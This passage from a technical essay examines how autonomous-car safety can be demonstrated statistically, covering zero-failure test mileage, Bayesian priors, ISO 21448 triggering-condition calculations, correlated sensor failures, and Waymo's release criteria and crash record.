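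The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in 10 billion hours. But separate teams can make the same mistakes, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates. Verifying independence would take as much testing as verifying the program's reliability directly.

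Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by comparing several kinds of evidence, including testing, reliability growth, redundancy and good engineering practice. Each kind supported only limited claims. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these still fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. Society could either use a system with such requirements despite limited confidence that it met its target, not use it, or openly accept a weaker target, at least at first.

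Other writers have since credited Littlewood and Strigini with fixed limits, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000 per use, but in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) the two deny having proposed any. The failure probability that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. A simple nuclear shutdown program with few inputs is easier to test than an air traffic control network.

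Littlewood and Strigini reject two responses to these results. Some engineers conclude that nobody should put probabilities on software faults, and others have used the results to defend certifying aircraft software by its development process, without proof of the required failure rate. The uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it, and a calculation that reveals weak grounds for confidence is useful to whoever must decide. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

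### Adding prior confidence to the test miles

The zero-event bound ignores everything engineers know about a car before they test it. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge in a prior, a probability distribution over possible death rates, which the assessor then updates with the test results. When there are few or no deaths in the test, however, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors could justify every detail of their prior.

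With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor has to specify much less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a demanding engineering goal ε, a confidence θ that the car already meets it, and the lowest death rate any car could achieve, given that tyres and engines sometimes fail. Many priors fit these statements. The method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car after the test, so the assessor's actual prior would give at least as much.

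If nobody dies during the test, the worst prior is simple. It puts probability θ on a death rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above the required limit R. To reach confidence c, the car must then drive about

n = ln[c(1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − c)θ)] ÷ (R − ε)

hours without a death.

The EU limit is 10⁻⁷, and an engineering goal might be ten times stricter, at 10⁻⁸. If an assessor starts out 90% confident that a car meets the goal, the odds are nine to one in its favour. After 8.3 million hours, a car at the goal has a 92% chance of a clean record and a car at the limit has a 44% chance, so a clean record is 2.1 times as likely from the car at the goal. That raises the odds to 19 to one (9 × 2.1), or 95% confidence, after 8.3 million hours instead of 30 million.

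The saving depends on θ, the assessor's prior confidence. At 50% confidence, the requirement is 33 million hours of driving, slightly more than the zero-event bound. At 80% it falls to 17 million, and an assessor who starts at 95% needs no test driving.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that relatively high prior confidence could make the required testing feasible. That confidence is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a halt, which engineers can verify by conventional methods because it may not need machine learning. The record of similar systems would show how often such verification had been right. But in the example, the assessor has to be 90% sure that the death rate is ten times lower than the limit before the car has driven on public roads. That is a stronger claim than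 the one the test is supposed to establish, and Littlewood and Strigini's work gives reason to doubt that evidence from design and verification can often support it. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too strict to verify in practice.

A death also raises the requirement more here than in the ordinary test. If the lowest achievable rate is 10⁻⁹ and one person dies, the requirement rises from 8.3 million hours to 54 million, more than the 47 million of the ordinary test that allows one death. This is because, under the worst prior, a good car would be so safe that a death is very unlikely, so a death is strong evidence that the car is bad.

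### When test miles stop counting

These calculations apply only if the system and its driving conditions stay the same. Developers of automated cars update their software frequently, and a new version may have a different death rate. Wachenfeld and Winner note that the count of test kilometres might have to restart after a change to the system. If the 1,000 taxis received a major update every six months, each version would drive only about 1.8 million hours. Even with no deaths, that would show only that its death rate is below about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 16 times the EU limit.

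Miles driven before a minor update can still count as evidence. If an unchanged safety subsystem prevents most accidents, Zhao and colleagues accept, as a first approximation, the assumption that the death rate stays the same after the update. For larger changes, they treat the rates before and after as two separate unknowns and let the assessor state what they know about how the two are related. If there is strong evidence that the new version is no worse, the old miles can help show that it is safe. The same method works when a car moves to easier roads. Someone still has to produce that evidence, though, and a retrained neural network can perform better on average while failing in situations that its predecessor handled.

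The test conditions also have to resemble the roads, weather and traffic that customers will encounter. Suppose a car causes 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour in dry weather and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in heavy snow, and that customers spend a tenth of their driving time in heavy snow and the rest in dry weather. The overall rate is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, twice the EU limit. If the test fleet drives only in dry weather, it has a 74% chance of completing 30 million hours without a death, which would wrongly suggest that the car meets the limit.

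Even on the right roads, miles may not be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a sudden change in driving conditions that causes a car to make a series of mistakes. In a fleet, every car runs the same software, so a single storm can expose the same weakness in many cars. If deaths came in groups of ten, a given death rate would mean a tenth as many fatal episodes, so ruling out a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would take 300 million hours without a death instead of 30 million.

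Salako and Zhao extended conservative Bayesian inference to assessors who doubt that the miles are independent. They found that testing is futile unless the assessor is confident enough at the start. If initial confidence is below a certain level, a long run without failures eventually reduces confidence in the system. This happens because a dangerous system whose failures cluster can go for a very long time without any, while a good system with rare, scattered failures should eventually have one. In some cases, a few failures would give the assessor more confidence than none. Salako and Zhao also identify conditions in which assuming independence supports suitably cautious claims. An assessor can't tell from a clean record alone which case applies, because it contains no failures to check for clustering.

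### Shortcuts to less driving

The simplest shortcut is to accept less certainty. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. For the EU limit, this would reduce the requirement to 7 million hours, but a car exactly at the limit would pass half the time. Betschinske and colleagues, who rated ten ways of reducing road tests in a 2025 review, consider this one a serious threat to validity. They have the same concern about choosing routes with unusually many hazards. Such routes produce more events per kilometre, but testers can't convert the results to ordinary driving without knowing how much more dangerous the routes are.

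Another approach is to count events that are more frequent than deaths, such as minor crashes and near misses. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers have about 174 reported crashes per death. If automated cars had the same ratio, testers could estimate their death rate from crashes within a few years. But Wachenfeld and Winner warn that automation may not reduce minor and severe accidents equally. A car that brakes gently and often might have many minor crashes but no fatal ones, and a car that parks perfectly might still fail to detect a pedestrian at full speed.

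Takeovers by safety drivers are an even weaker substitute. They depend partly on how cautious the driver is, and most of the situations would not have ended in a death without the takeover. Zhao and colleagues think extrapolating the trend in takeovers can help developers plan testing but should not be the basis for safety decisions.

Extreme-value analysis uses near misses more systematically. Testers record how close each encounter came to a collision, for example by the seconds left before impact. They fit a statistical curve to the closest encounters and extend it to zero seconds to estimate the collision rate, even if no collision has occurred. The method resembles estimating the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of river levels. It works only if collisions are the extreme end of the same process that produces near misses. A car that brakes slightly late will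 have many near misses, but one that fails to recognise an overturned lorry may give no warning until it hits one. Betschinske and colleagues find that the method's effect is easy to quantify, but that the threat to its validity ranges from slight to serious, depending on how testers apply it.

Simulation offers by far the most miles. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation and about 20 million on roads, according to Zhao and colleagues. Testers can also repeat a simulated journey after every update. Littlewood and Strigini agree that fast computers make very long tests feasible, but point out that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and whether it can recognise a failure. If an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the simulator omits a hazard serious enough to make the car exceed the risk limit, no amount of simulated driving can raise confidence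 that the car meets the limit above 90%. Betschinske and colleagues rate virtual road testing as not yet ready for this use, partly because essential validation is missing. Virtual road testing also requires full access to the car's software, which an outside assessor may not have.

Ratings of Bayesian methods in the same review range from good to poor, and all ten approaches have substantial shortcomings. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that no alternative can fully replace driving on real roads. Kalra and Paddock suggested in 2016 that uncertainty would remain after every feasible test, and recommended pilot programmes with rules that regulators revise as evidence accumulates.

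Industry guidance has settled on amounts of driving that are feasible for manufacturers. A draft of the technical specification ISO/TS 5083, quoted by Betschinske and colleagues, suggested that cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over need about as much road testing as today's driver-assistance systems, which a person supervises throughout. That is far less than the zero-event bound requires, so feasible road tests cannot support the numerical target by themselves.

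## Dividing an accident target among triggering conditions

Automated cars make dangerous mistakes far more often than they kill anyone. ISO 21448 therefore shows how to work backwards from a tolerated rate of harm to a tolerated rate of mistakes, which testers can check with much less driving. The calculation requires a model of what causes the mistakes and how often they injure someone.

### From ice on a lorry to an injury

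The standard describes harm as the end of a causal chain. The chain starts with a functional insufficiency, a weakness in the car's specification or performance. The weakness stays hidden until the car meets a triggering condition, a circumstance in a driving scenario that exposes it. The car then shows hazardous behaviour, an action or omission that can lead to harm. If this happens when someone could be hurt, the result is a hazardous event, which may end in harm.

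Putze and colleagues illustrate the chain with a lorry that has plates of ice on its roof. An automated car behind it can get into trouble in two ways:

| Link in the chain | Following too closely | Swerving badly |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Ice lies on the lorry's roof | Ice falls off the lorry |
| Functional insufficiency | The sensors can barely observe the lorry's load | The specification contains an inadequate evasive manoeuvre |
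| Hazardous behaviour | The car doesn't increase its distance | The car swerves |
| Hazardous event | The ice starts to fall | Another vehicle is in the next lane |
| Harm | The ice hits the car and injures its passengers | The car hits the other vehicle, or the ice hits the car |

The ice can still hit a swerving car if the car's collision-avoidance system cuts the manoeuvre short to avoid hitting the vehicle in the next lane. So two unrelated weaknesses, one in the sensors and one in the planning, can cause the same injury.

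### From a limit on deaths to a limit on mistakes

Annex C.2 of ISO 21448 gives an example of the backward calculation. It uses the formula

A_H = R_HB · P(E|HB) · P(C|E) · P(S|C).

- A_H is the acceptance criterion, the tolerated rate of the harm.
- R_HB is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour.
- P(E|HB) is the probability that the behaviour occurs in circumstances where it can cause harm.
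- P(C|E) is the probability that nobody can then bring the situation under control.
- P(S|C) is the probability that the uncontrolled situation causes harm as severe as the criterion specifies.

Suppose needless braking may cause at most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Suppose also, with invented values, that another vehicle is close behind in 5% of cases, that its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those, and that 1% of the collisions are fatal. One needless braking in 20,000 then causes a death, so the car may brake needlessly at most 0.002 times per hour, or once every 500 hours. By the zero-event bound, about 1,500 hours without needless braking would support that rate at 95% confidence, whereas testing the death rate directly would take 30 million hours without a death.

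The test drive measures only how often the car brakes needlessly. The claim that this braking is nearly always harmless depends on the three factors of 5%, 10% and 1%. If each is really twice as high, the car causes eight times as many deaths as the limit allows.

Testing the car can't settle the factors any faster. Confirming that no more than 1% of the collisions are fatal would take about 300 collisions without a death. Needless braking at the tolerable rate causes one collision per 100,000 hours, so collecting 300 would again take 30 million hours. The factors have to come from other sources, such as accident records for ordinary cars, and someone has to argue that those sources apply. Betschinske and colleagues also point out that the formula has no confidence levels for the factors. In the example, the 95% applies only to the rate of braking. Estimates of the harm from AI misuse multiply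 uncertain factors in a similar way.

Another annex of the standard splits the rate of the hazardous behaviour into two factors. A car can fail to detect an object only if an object is present, so the rate of missed objects equals the rate at which objects appear times the probability of missing one. Engineers can estimate the two factors separately, using different methods. If each estimate has 97.5% confidence, the result has at least 95% confidence, because the two 2.5% chances of error add up to at most 5%.

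### Three faults and a corrected bound

Putze and colleagues found three faults in the Annex C.2 formula.

The first concerns the conditional probabilities. P(S|C) should depend on the whole history of the event, including the behaviour and the circumstances, and not just on the loss of control. Suppose low sun makes the car brake needlessly and also dazzles the driver behind, who then fails to avoid a collision in 30% of cases instead of the usual 10%. An engineer who uses the usual figure will tolerate three times as much of this braking as the target allows.

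The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can cause the same harm. In the lorry example, if a manufacturer allocated to following distance the whole limit on injuries from falling ice, none of that limit would remain for the bad swerve.

Finally, the annex assumes that the three factors are known from field data, as if they were the same for every car. But a car's design and choice of route affect the situations it encounters. An automated car whose routing favours motorways, or that can operate only behind another vehicle, will spend more time behind lorries than the average car. Each factor therefore needs evidence for the system in question, or a justification for using other data.

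Putze and colleagues propose an upper bound instead:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B|T) · P(E|B,T) · P(H|E,B,T).

Here T is a triggering condition, B a hazardous behaviour, E a hazardous event and H the harm. The sum runs over all known combinations of T, B and E that can lead to H.

Invented values for the lorry show how this works. Suppose the car is behind an icy lorry once per 1,000 hours and fails to drop back in half of those cases. The ice falls one time in 1,000, and when it falls on a car that is too close, it kills someone one time in 100. That makes 5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. In the second chain, ice falls in front of the car once per million hours. If the car swerves badly in 20% of those cases, has a vehicle beside it in 30% of the bad swerves, and causes a death in 5% of the resulting hazardous events, this adds 3 × 10⁻⁹. Together the two chains use 8% of a limit of 10⁻⁷, so a dozen problems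 with the same total risk would use nearly all of it.

Dividing the limit among many causes also makes testing harder. Suppose needless braking has 50 known causes, and each gets an equal share of the 0.002 occurrences per hour. To be 95% confident about all 50 at once, the manufacturer can aim for 99.9% confidence in each, which takes about 170,000 hours of driving without needless braking, compared with 1,500 for the undivided limit. In return, engineers can reproduce many of the causes on a test track or in simulation instead of waiting for them on the road.

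The sum can be too high, because it counts an accident twice if two combinations contribute to it. More seriously, it can be too low. Putze and colleagues assume that the harm occurs only through identified combinations, so a triggering condition missing from the list adds nothing to the calculated risk, however dangerous it is.

### Estimating the factors from driving data and simulation

De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, offer a way to measure the factors instead of asking experts for them. They count how often a type of scenario occurs in recorded driving, simulate how the system responds to many variations of it, and estimate the probability of injury in each simulated collision. The risk is the product of three quantities:

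- Exposure is the number of such scenarios per hour.
- Severity is the average probability of injury per scenario if no human intervenes.
- Controllability is the share of that injury risk that remains when a human driver can step in. It is 1 if the driver makes no difference and 0 if the driver prevents all harm.

Their case study examined adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead while a human driver stands by. Twenty experienced drivers each drove a 50 km route six times, producing 63 hours of data. For each scenario type, the researchers ran 10,000 simulations based on the recordings. They then concentrated further simulations on variations resembling the 200 most critical runs and corrected the result for this bias. A statistical model fitted to 1,406 real rear-end crashes gave the probability of a moderate or worse injury at each impact speed.

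| Scenario | Exposure per hour | Severity | Controllability | Injuries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes | 20.6 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.025 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 4.7 | about 4 × 10⁻⁶ | almost 1 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The car approaches a slower vehicle | 4.6 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.000008 | 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The total is about one injury per 43,000 hours. Three-quarters of the injuries come from vehicles cutting in, where the human driver has too little time to help. Without the driver, the same figures imply about one injury per 2,900 hours. Cruise control was not designed to work without a driver, but the difference shows how much a driver-assistance system's safety record can depend on the driver.

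De Gelder and colleagues then added two triggering conditions. When the car could brake only weakly, as on a slippery road, the risk from a braking vehicle ahead was about 50 times higher. Fog that limited the driver's view to 60 metres did not change the risk from a braking vehicle, but it greatly increased the risk when approaching a slower one, because the driver could no longer see it in time.

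These results assume the triggering condition is present, so an engineer still has to multiply them by how often it occurs. If roads were that slippery for 1% of driving time, the average risk from braking vehicles would rise by about half. At 10%, it would be almost six times as high. This calculation works only if slippery roads don't change how often or how hard other drivers brake, an assumption de Gelder and colleagues consider difficult to justify.

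The numbers are rough even without triggering conditions. The statistical error for approaching a slower vehicle is almost as large as the estimate. The recordings cover one route, in daylight and good weather, and the simulation uses simple models of the car and its driver. Exposure also differs between places. *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment* (Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, 2023) compared vehicles cutting in on Dutch and German motorways. The most common gap was 0.65 seconds in the Netherlands and 0.85 seconds in Germany, though the German data covered only 2,500 km.

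Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW used this kind of calculation to assess a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They find ISO 21448 vague about how to turn a limit for the whole vehicle into requirements for its parts. In their framework, engineers give each hazard scenario a maximum number of injuries per hour and use it to calculate how often the car may behave dangerously in that scenario. If the car can't meet the requirement, the manufacturer can restrict its use, for example by switching the system off in rain. Such restrictions usually reduce risk more than any other measure. They can also make the acceptance criterion stricter, because human drivers may have fewer accidents in the remaining conditions.

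The sum of the risks from all scenario types is an upper bound on the total risk, provided that the types cover everything the car can encounter. De Gelder and colleagues mention an existing list of 67 types as a starting point and expect that complex surroundings will need more, but they do not say how many are enough. Op den Camp and colleagues warn against testing only situations that are critical for human drivers, because a system with a different design may fail in situations that people find easy.

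### Triggering conditions nobody has listed

ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios also meets the acceptance criteria, and recommends exploratory driving and long fleet tests for this purpose. But Werling and colleagues know of no method that can be said to find every hazard, even for a car that only drives in traffic jams.

Rare conditions are a particular problem when there are many of them. If 1,000 different triggering conditions each occur once per million hours, the car meets one of them every 1,000 hours on average. After 10,000 hours, the testers will have seen about ten and will not know what the other 990 are. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* warns that with such a distribution, finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost more than any developer can afford, even if all evidence about the known ones suggests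 that the car is safe.

Good–Turing estimation estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once by the total number of observations. Linguists use it for unseen words and ecologists for unseen species. In the example, ten conditions each appeared once in 10,000 hours, so the estimate is that the car will meet a new one about every 1,000 hours, which is correct.

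*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies this idea to deployed machine-learning systems. It extends the estimate beyond conditions that have never appeared to include those that have appeared too rarely to trust the system's performance in them. This is useful for triggering conditions too, since one uneventful encounter with black ice is little evidence of how a car handles it.

Another method is based on the coupon collector's problem, the puzzle of how many packets someone must buy to get every card in a set. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) adds a hypothetical category with a chosen frequency and calculates how many scenarios must be recorded to see every category, including that one. Testers need about 300,000 scenarios to be 95% sure of seeing a particular category that makes up one in 100,000 scenarios, and about 760,000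 to be 95% sure of seeing all of 100 categories that rare.

Neither method shows how dangerous the missing conditions are. If a car meets a new condition every 1,000 hours, and unlisted conditions are allowed a tenth of the EU's limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, then no more than one such encounter in 100,000 may be fatal. Nobody can measure that fraction for conditions nobody has seen. The alternative is to show that new conditions hardly ever occur. Showing that they occur less than once per ten million hours takes 30 million hours of driving without a new one, which is as long as the test for deaths that the calculation was meant to avoid.

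Both methods also depend on how testers sort what they record. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 1,104 hours of simulated driving into 113,767 segments. In one of its classification schemes, 15 of the 175 observed classes contained three-quarters of the segments, so most classes were rare. A coarser scheme would have had fewer rare classes and made the same driving look more complete. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) points out that a database can score highly for coverage even if its scenarios lack relevant details. For example, if testers don't record what is on lorries' roofs, scenarios with ice-free lorries will seem to cover lorries carrying ice.

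Engineers can detect some unlisted conditions from the car's errors. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes linked by probabilities, to model how known conditions affect what the car perceives. If a statistical test shows more errors than the model can explain, the method adds a new triggering condition to account for them, and engineers can then look for the cause. The method can't detect a condition that hasn't yet caused any errors in the data.

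For an AI model with unintended aims, the equivalent list would have to include every route by which it could do harm.

### Perception failures without a clear cause

Automated cars rely on neural networks to recognise pedestrians and other objects. These networks can fail because of combinations of circumstances that are harmless individually, such as a grey coat, wet asphalt and light from a shop window. An engineer might think of ice on a lorry, but these combinations are harder to anticipate because there are so many of them. Twenty circumstances that are each either present or absent produce more than a million combinations.

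Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within a metre. No current perception system can always meet it. Engineers can improve the system, but they can never be certain that it will work under a new combination of circumstances. ISO 26262 fits this situation poorly because it calls for engineers to correct every error they find.

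*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of unfamiliar input. Some examples resemble familiar ones so closely that developers can generate and label them automatically, for instance by altering existing images. For the rest, the paper suggests searching the rare parts of the input distribution, especially borderline cases that are hard for a network to classify. Developers could also argue that errors on unfamiliar cases hardly matter because nearly all safety-relevant cases are familiar or close to familiar. They would then have to show that unfamiliar cases have a very small probability, which they would estimate by methods like those above.

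In BMW's framework, engineers treat the perception system's errors as random, measure their size and frequency in different conditions, and simulate how often they lead to a collision. This doesn't require a named cause for every failure, but the measurements have to include the conditions in which the errors cluster, just as test drives do.

### Sensors that fail together

Cars can compensate for a failed sensor by carrying others of a different type. Werling and colleagues calculate the benefit for a car with a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The car brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. If the sensors fail independently, the estimated probability that the car doesn't brake is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. Reaching the same estimate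 by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, so redundancy reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

The saving disappears if the sensors tend to fail at the same time. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, consider two subsystems that each fail with probability p. The probability that both fail is about

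ρp + p²,

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Take two subsystems that each miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. A correlation of just 0.01 makes this about once in a million.

Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly testing a car's perception against human drivers would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost at least €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's 2019 GDP. Using two independent subsystems would reduce the number of images to 52 million, which is large but conceivable, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to about 37 billion.

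The measured correlations were much higher. Pairs of simple neural networks trained to recognise handwritten letters or objects in small photographs had error correlations of 0.71 to 0.74 when they learned from the same images, and 0.57 to 0.66 when they learned from different ones. At a correlation of 0.6, the second network would correct only about 40% of the first one's errors, if errors are rare. Giving the networks different designs made almost no difference. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it also made the individual networks worse. Using different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, though not nearly enough for the full saving.

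Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't apply directly to real cameras, lidars and radars. Different types of sensor have different weaknesses, so direct sunlight can blind a camera while a radar continues to measure distances. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles (2026)* describes faults that defeat this kind of redundancy. Software can freeze or delay the data before the car combines it, and a calibration fault can shift the apparent positions of objects while every sensor seems to be working normally. Sensors can also share a blind spot. A camera, a lidar and a radar mounted lower than a lorry's roof will all miss the ice on top of it. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture (2026)* concludes that engineers should judge redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors.

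ISO 21448 allows less strict targets for redundant subsystems if they have no failure modes in common. Engineers can also use statistical models that allow for some dependence between sensors, if they know how strong it is. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that even if the true correlation is zero, showing that it is low enough to justify the full saving in testing takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion for redundant programs that vote on an output.

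## What release decisions and deployed fleets show about residual risk

When companies first carried passengers without a human driver, none had driven hundreds of millions of driverless miles, so each had to approve its service on other evidence and then check that decision against what happened on the road. Waymo has published details of both steps.

### How Waymo approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a release is ready. Each review covers one configuration of hardware and software, and the conditions, cities and fleet size Waymo plans for it.

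| Criterion | Main evidence | Role of statistics |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Analyses of what could cause each hazard | Estimated probability of each cause |
| Cybersecurity | Difficulty and impact of possible attacks | Little |
| Verification and validation | Tests attached to each written requirement | Little: tests pass or fail |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start | Scores against a model driver |
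| Predicted collision risk | Real and simulated collisions | Rates per million miles against human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slowing | Rates against targets |
| Rules of the road | Scenario tests and monitoring of the fleet | Rates against targets for priority rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable events with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Results of other criteria, judged qualitatively |
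| High severity | Scenarios that could cause grave injuries | Coverage, and how often new scenarios turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, graded by the worst plausible outcome | Share of bugs resolved |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | Rough grades of likelihood and severity |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service | Little |

Predicted collision risk is the closest to a numerical acceptance criterion. Engineers estimate it from actual collisions and from simulations of how other encounters could have ended, and they can include data from earlier releases whose behavior is still relevant. This gives them many more events than waiting for deaths would, but the simulations may be inaccurate, and miles driven before an update may not reflect how the current release drives.

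Collision avoidance testing uses a stricter comparison. Waymo's internal benchmark is an unimpaired driver who is already watching the conflict develop, so a car can't pass just because the human average includes drunk drivers.

The paper contains no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues think industry and regulators will have to agree on what to measure, and then on minimum benchmarks. They also think the risks from all sources can't yet be added up into one figure, so people at Waymo weigh the twelve results together, and no criterion formally outranks the others. One failing indicator seldom leads them to call the risk unreasonable, although single events have blocked deployments.

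Three groups at Waymo share the release decision. The specialist in charge of each method proposes targets and reports how the release performed. A committee of senior leaders turns these reports into a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets before the review and approves the release after it. Because Waymo keeps most of the targets private, outsiders can examine the procedure but can't check whether a given release passed.

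The board can also attach limits to its approval. It can exclude driving in dense fog, introduce the software to a few cars at a time, or cap the number of miles the fleet may drive. Suppose a new release is ten times as deadly per mile as the average American driver, or one death per 7.4 million miles. With a cap of one million miles, the chance that the release kills anyone before the next review is about 13%. The cap limits the total harm if the approval was a mistake, so the board can approve a car on incomplete evidence. But it doesn't change the risk per mile, so it can't bring a car below a limit such as the EU's 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

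### What a safety case adds to the numbers

Waymo (2025) acknowledges that companies have no consensus on how to build the case for releasing a driverless car. Two documents offer a common structure. UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, lists what a safety case for an autonomous product has to cover and calls for an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a pass mark for driving. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems, work that produces much of the evidence for such a case.

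A safety case states which claim each number is meant to support and what else must be true for it to do so. A low crash rate on city streets supports a claim about city streets, but extending that claim to motorways takes a further argument, which an assessor can challenge. Under UL 4600, developers should also keep measuring after release whether their assumptions hold. If a safety case assumes that cars stay stopped for school buses, the developer should track how often they do, even if nobody gets hurt.

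Waymo assigns the writing of its safety case to safety experts who did not develop or run the approval methods, and a separate internal reviewer checks for bias. This protects against some blind spots, but the experts and the reviewer all work for the company whose product they assess.

### Injuries over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to figures Waymo (2026) released in September. The table compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance. The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals assume that crashes follow a Poisson process and that the human crash rate is known exactly.

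| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The comparison includes all crashes, regardless of fault. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, and those that injured cyclists by 86%. Rear-end crashes fell the least, by 48%, and now make up almost half of injury crashes.

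The human benchmark uses police crash records and official mileage for passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. This weighting matters because crash rates vary by location: the benchmark rate of human injury crashes per mile is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. These local adjustments answer part of Koopman and Widen's objection to national averages.

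Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage records are annual averages. It also can't compare its cars with only sober drivers, because nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. The total combines many versions of the software, so it describes the service's history better than it describes the latest release.

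Insurance claims provide a partial check. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo on a study of 3.8 million driverless miles, which found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a larger study of 25.3 million miles, in which property claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower. Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer equipment explains little of the difference. Claims don't depend on whether the police wrote a report, but Waymo took part in this research too.

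*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among all operators of driverless cars with the mix among human drivers, which doesn't require mileage figures. Intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of the driverless cars' crashes, which is consistent with Waymo's results. The method can't show whether driverless cars have fewer crashes per mile overall.

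Anyone can recalculate Waymo's figures, because US law requires operators to report these crashes and the company publishes its mileage. The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. Even if the human benchmark for injury crashes were double the true rate, the reduction would still be about 64%.

### Too few miles to settle the question of deaths

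Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because its cars haven't driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference. At the national rate of one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would cause between three and four deaths over 271 million miles.

The three crashes in the top row of the table could include fatal ones. If nobody died, Waymo's total would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's test requires. If one person died, the same test would require about 435 million miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, Waymo's total comes to 9 million hours, less than a third of what a failure-free test of the EU's indicative limit requires.

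A 95% reduction in serious crashes is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but deaths may not fall by the same proportion. Waymo also simulated how its software would have handled fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations show that the software avoids many of the mistakes that kill people today, but not how often it would make fatal mistakes of its own, because they include only crashes that humans had.

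### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which a car should normally clear the road, so the taxi tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath. Hawkins (2023) reported in *Waymo has 7.1 million driverless miles* that the taxi dragged her 20 feet and that Cruise allegedly withheld footage of this from the authorities.

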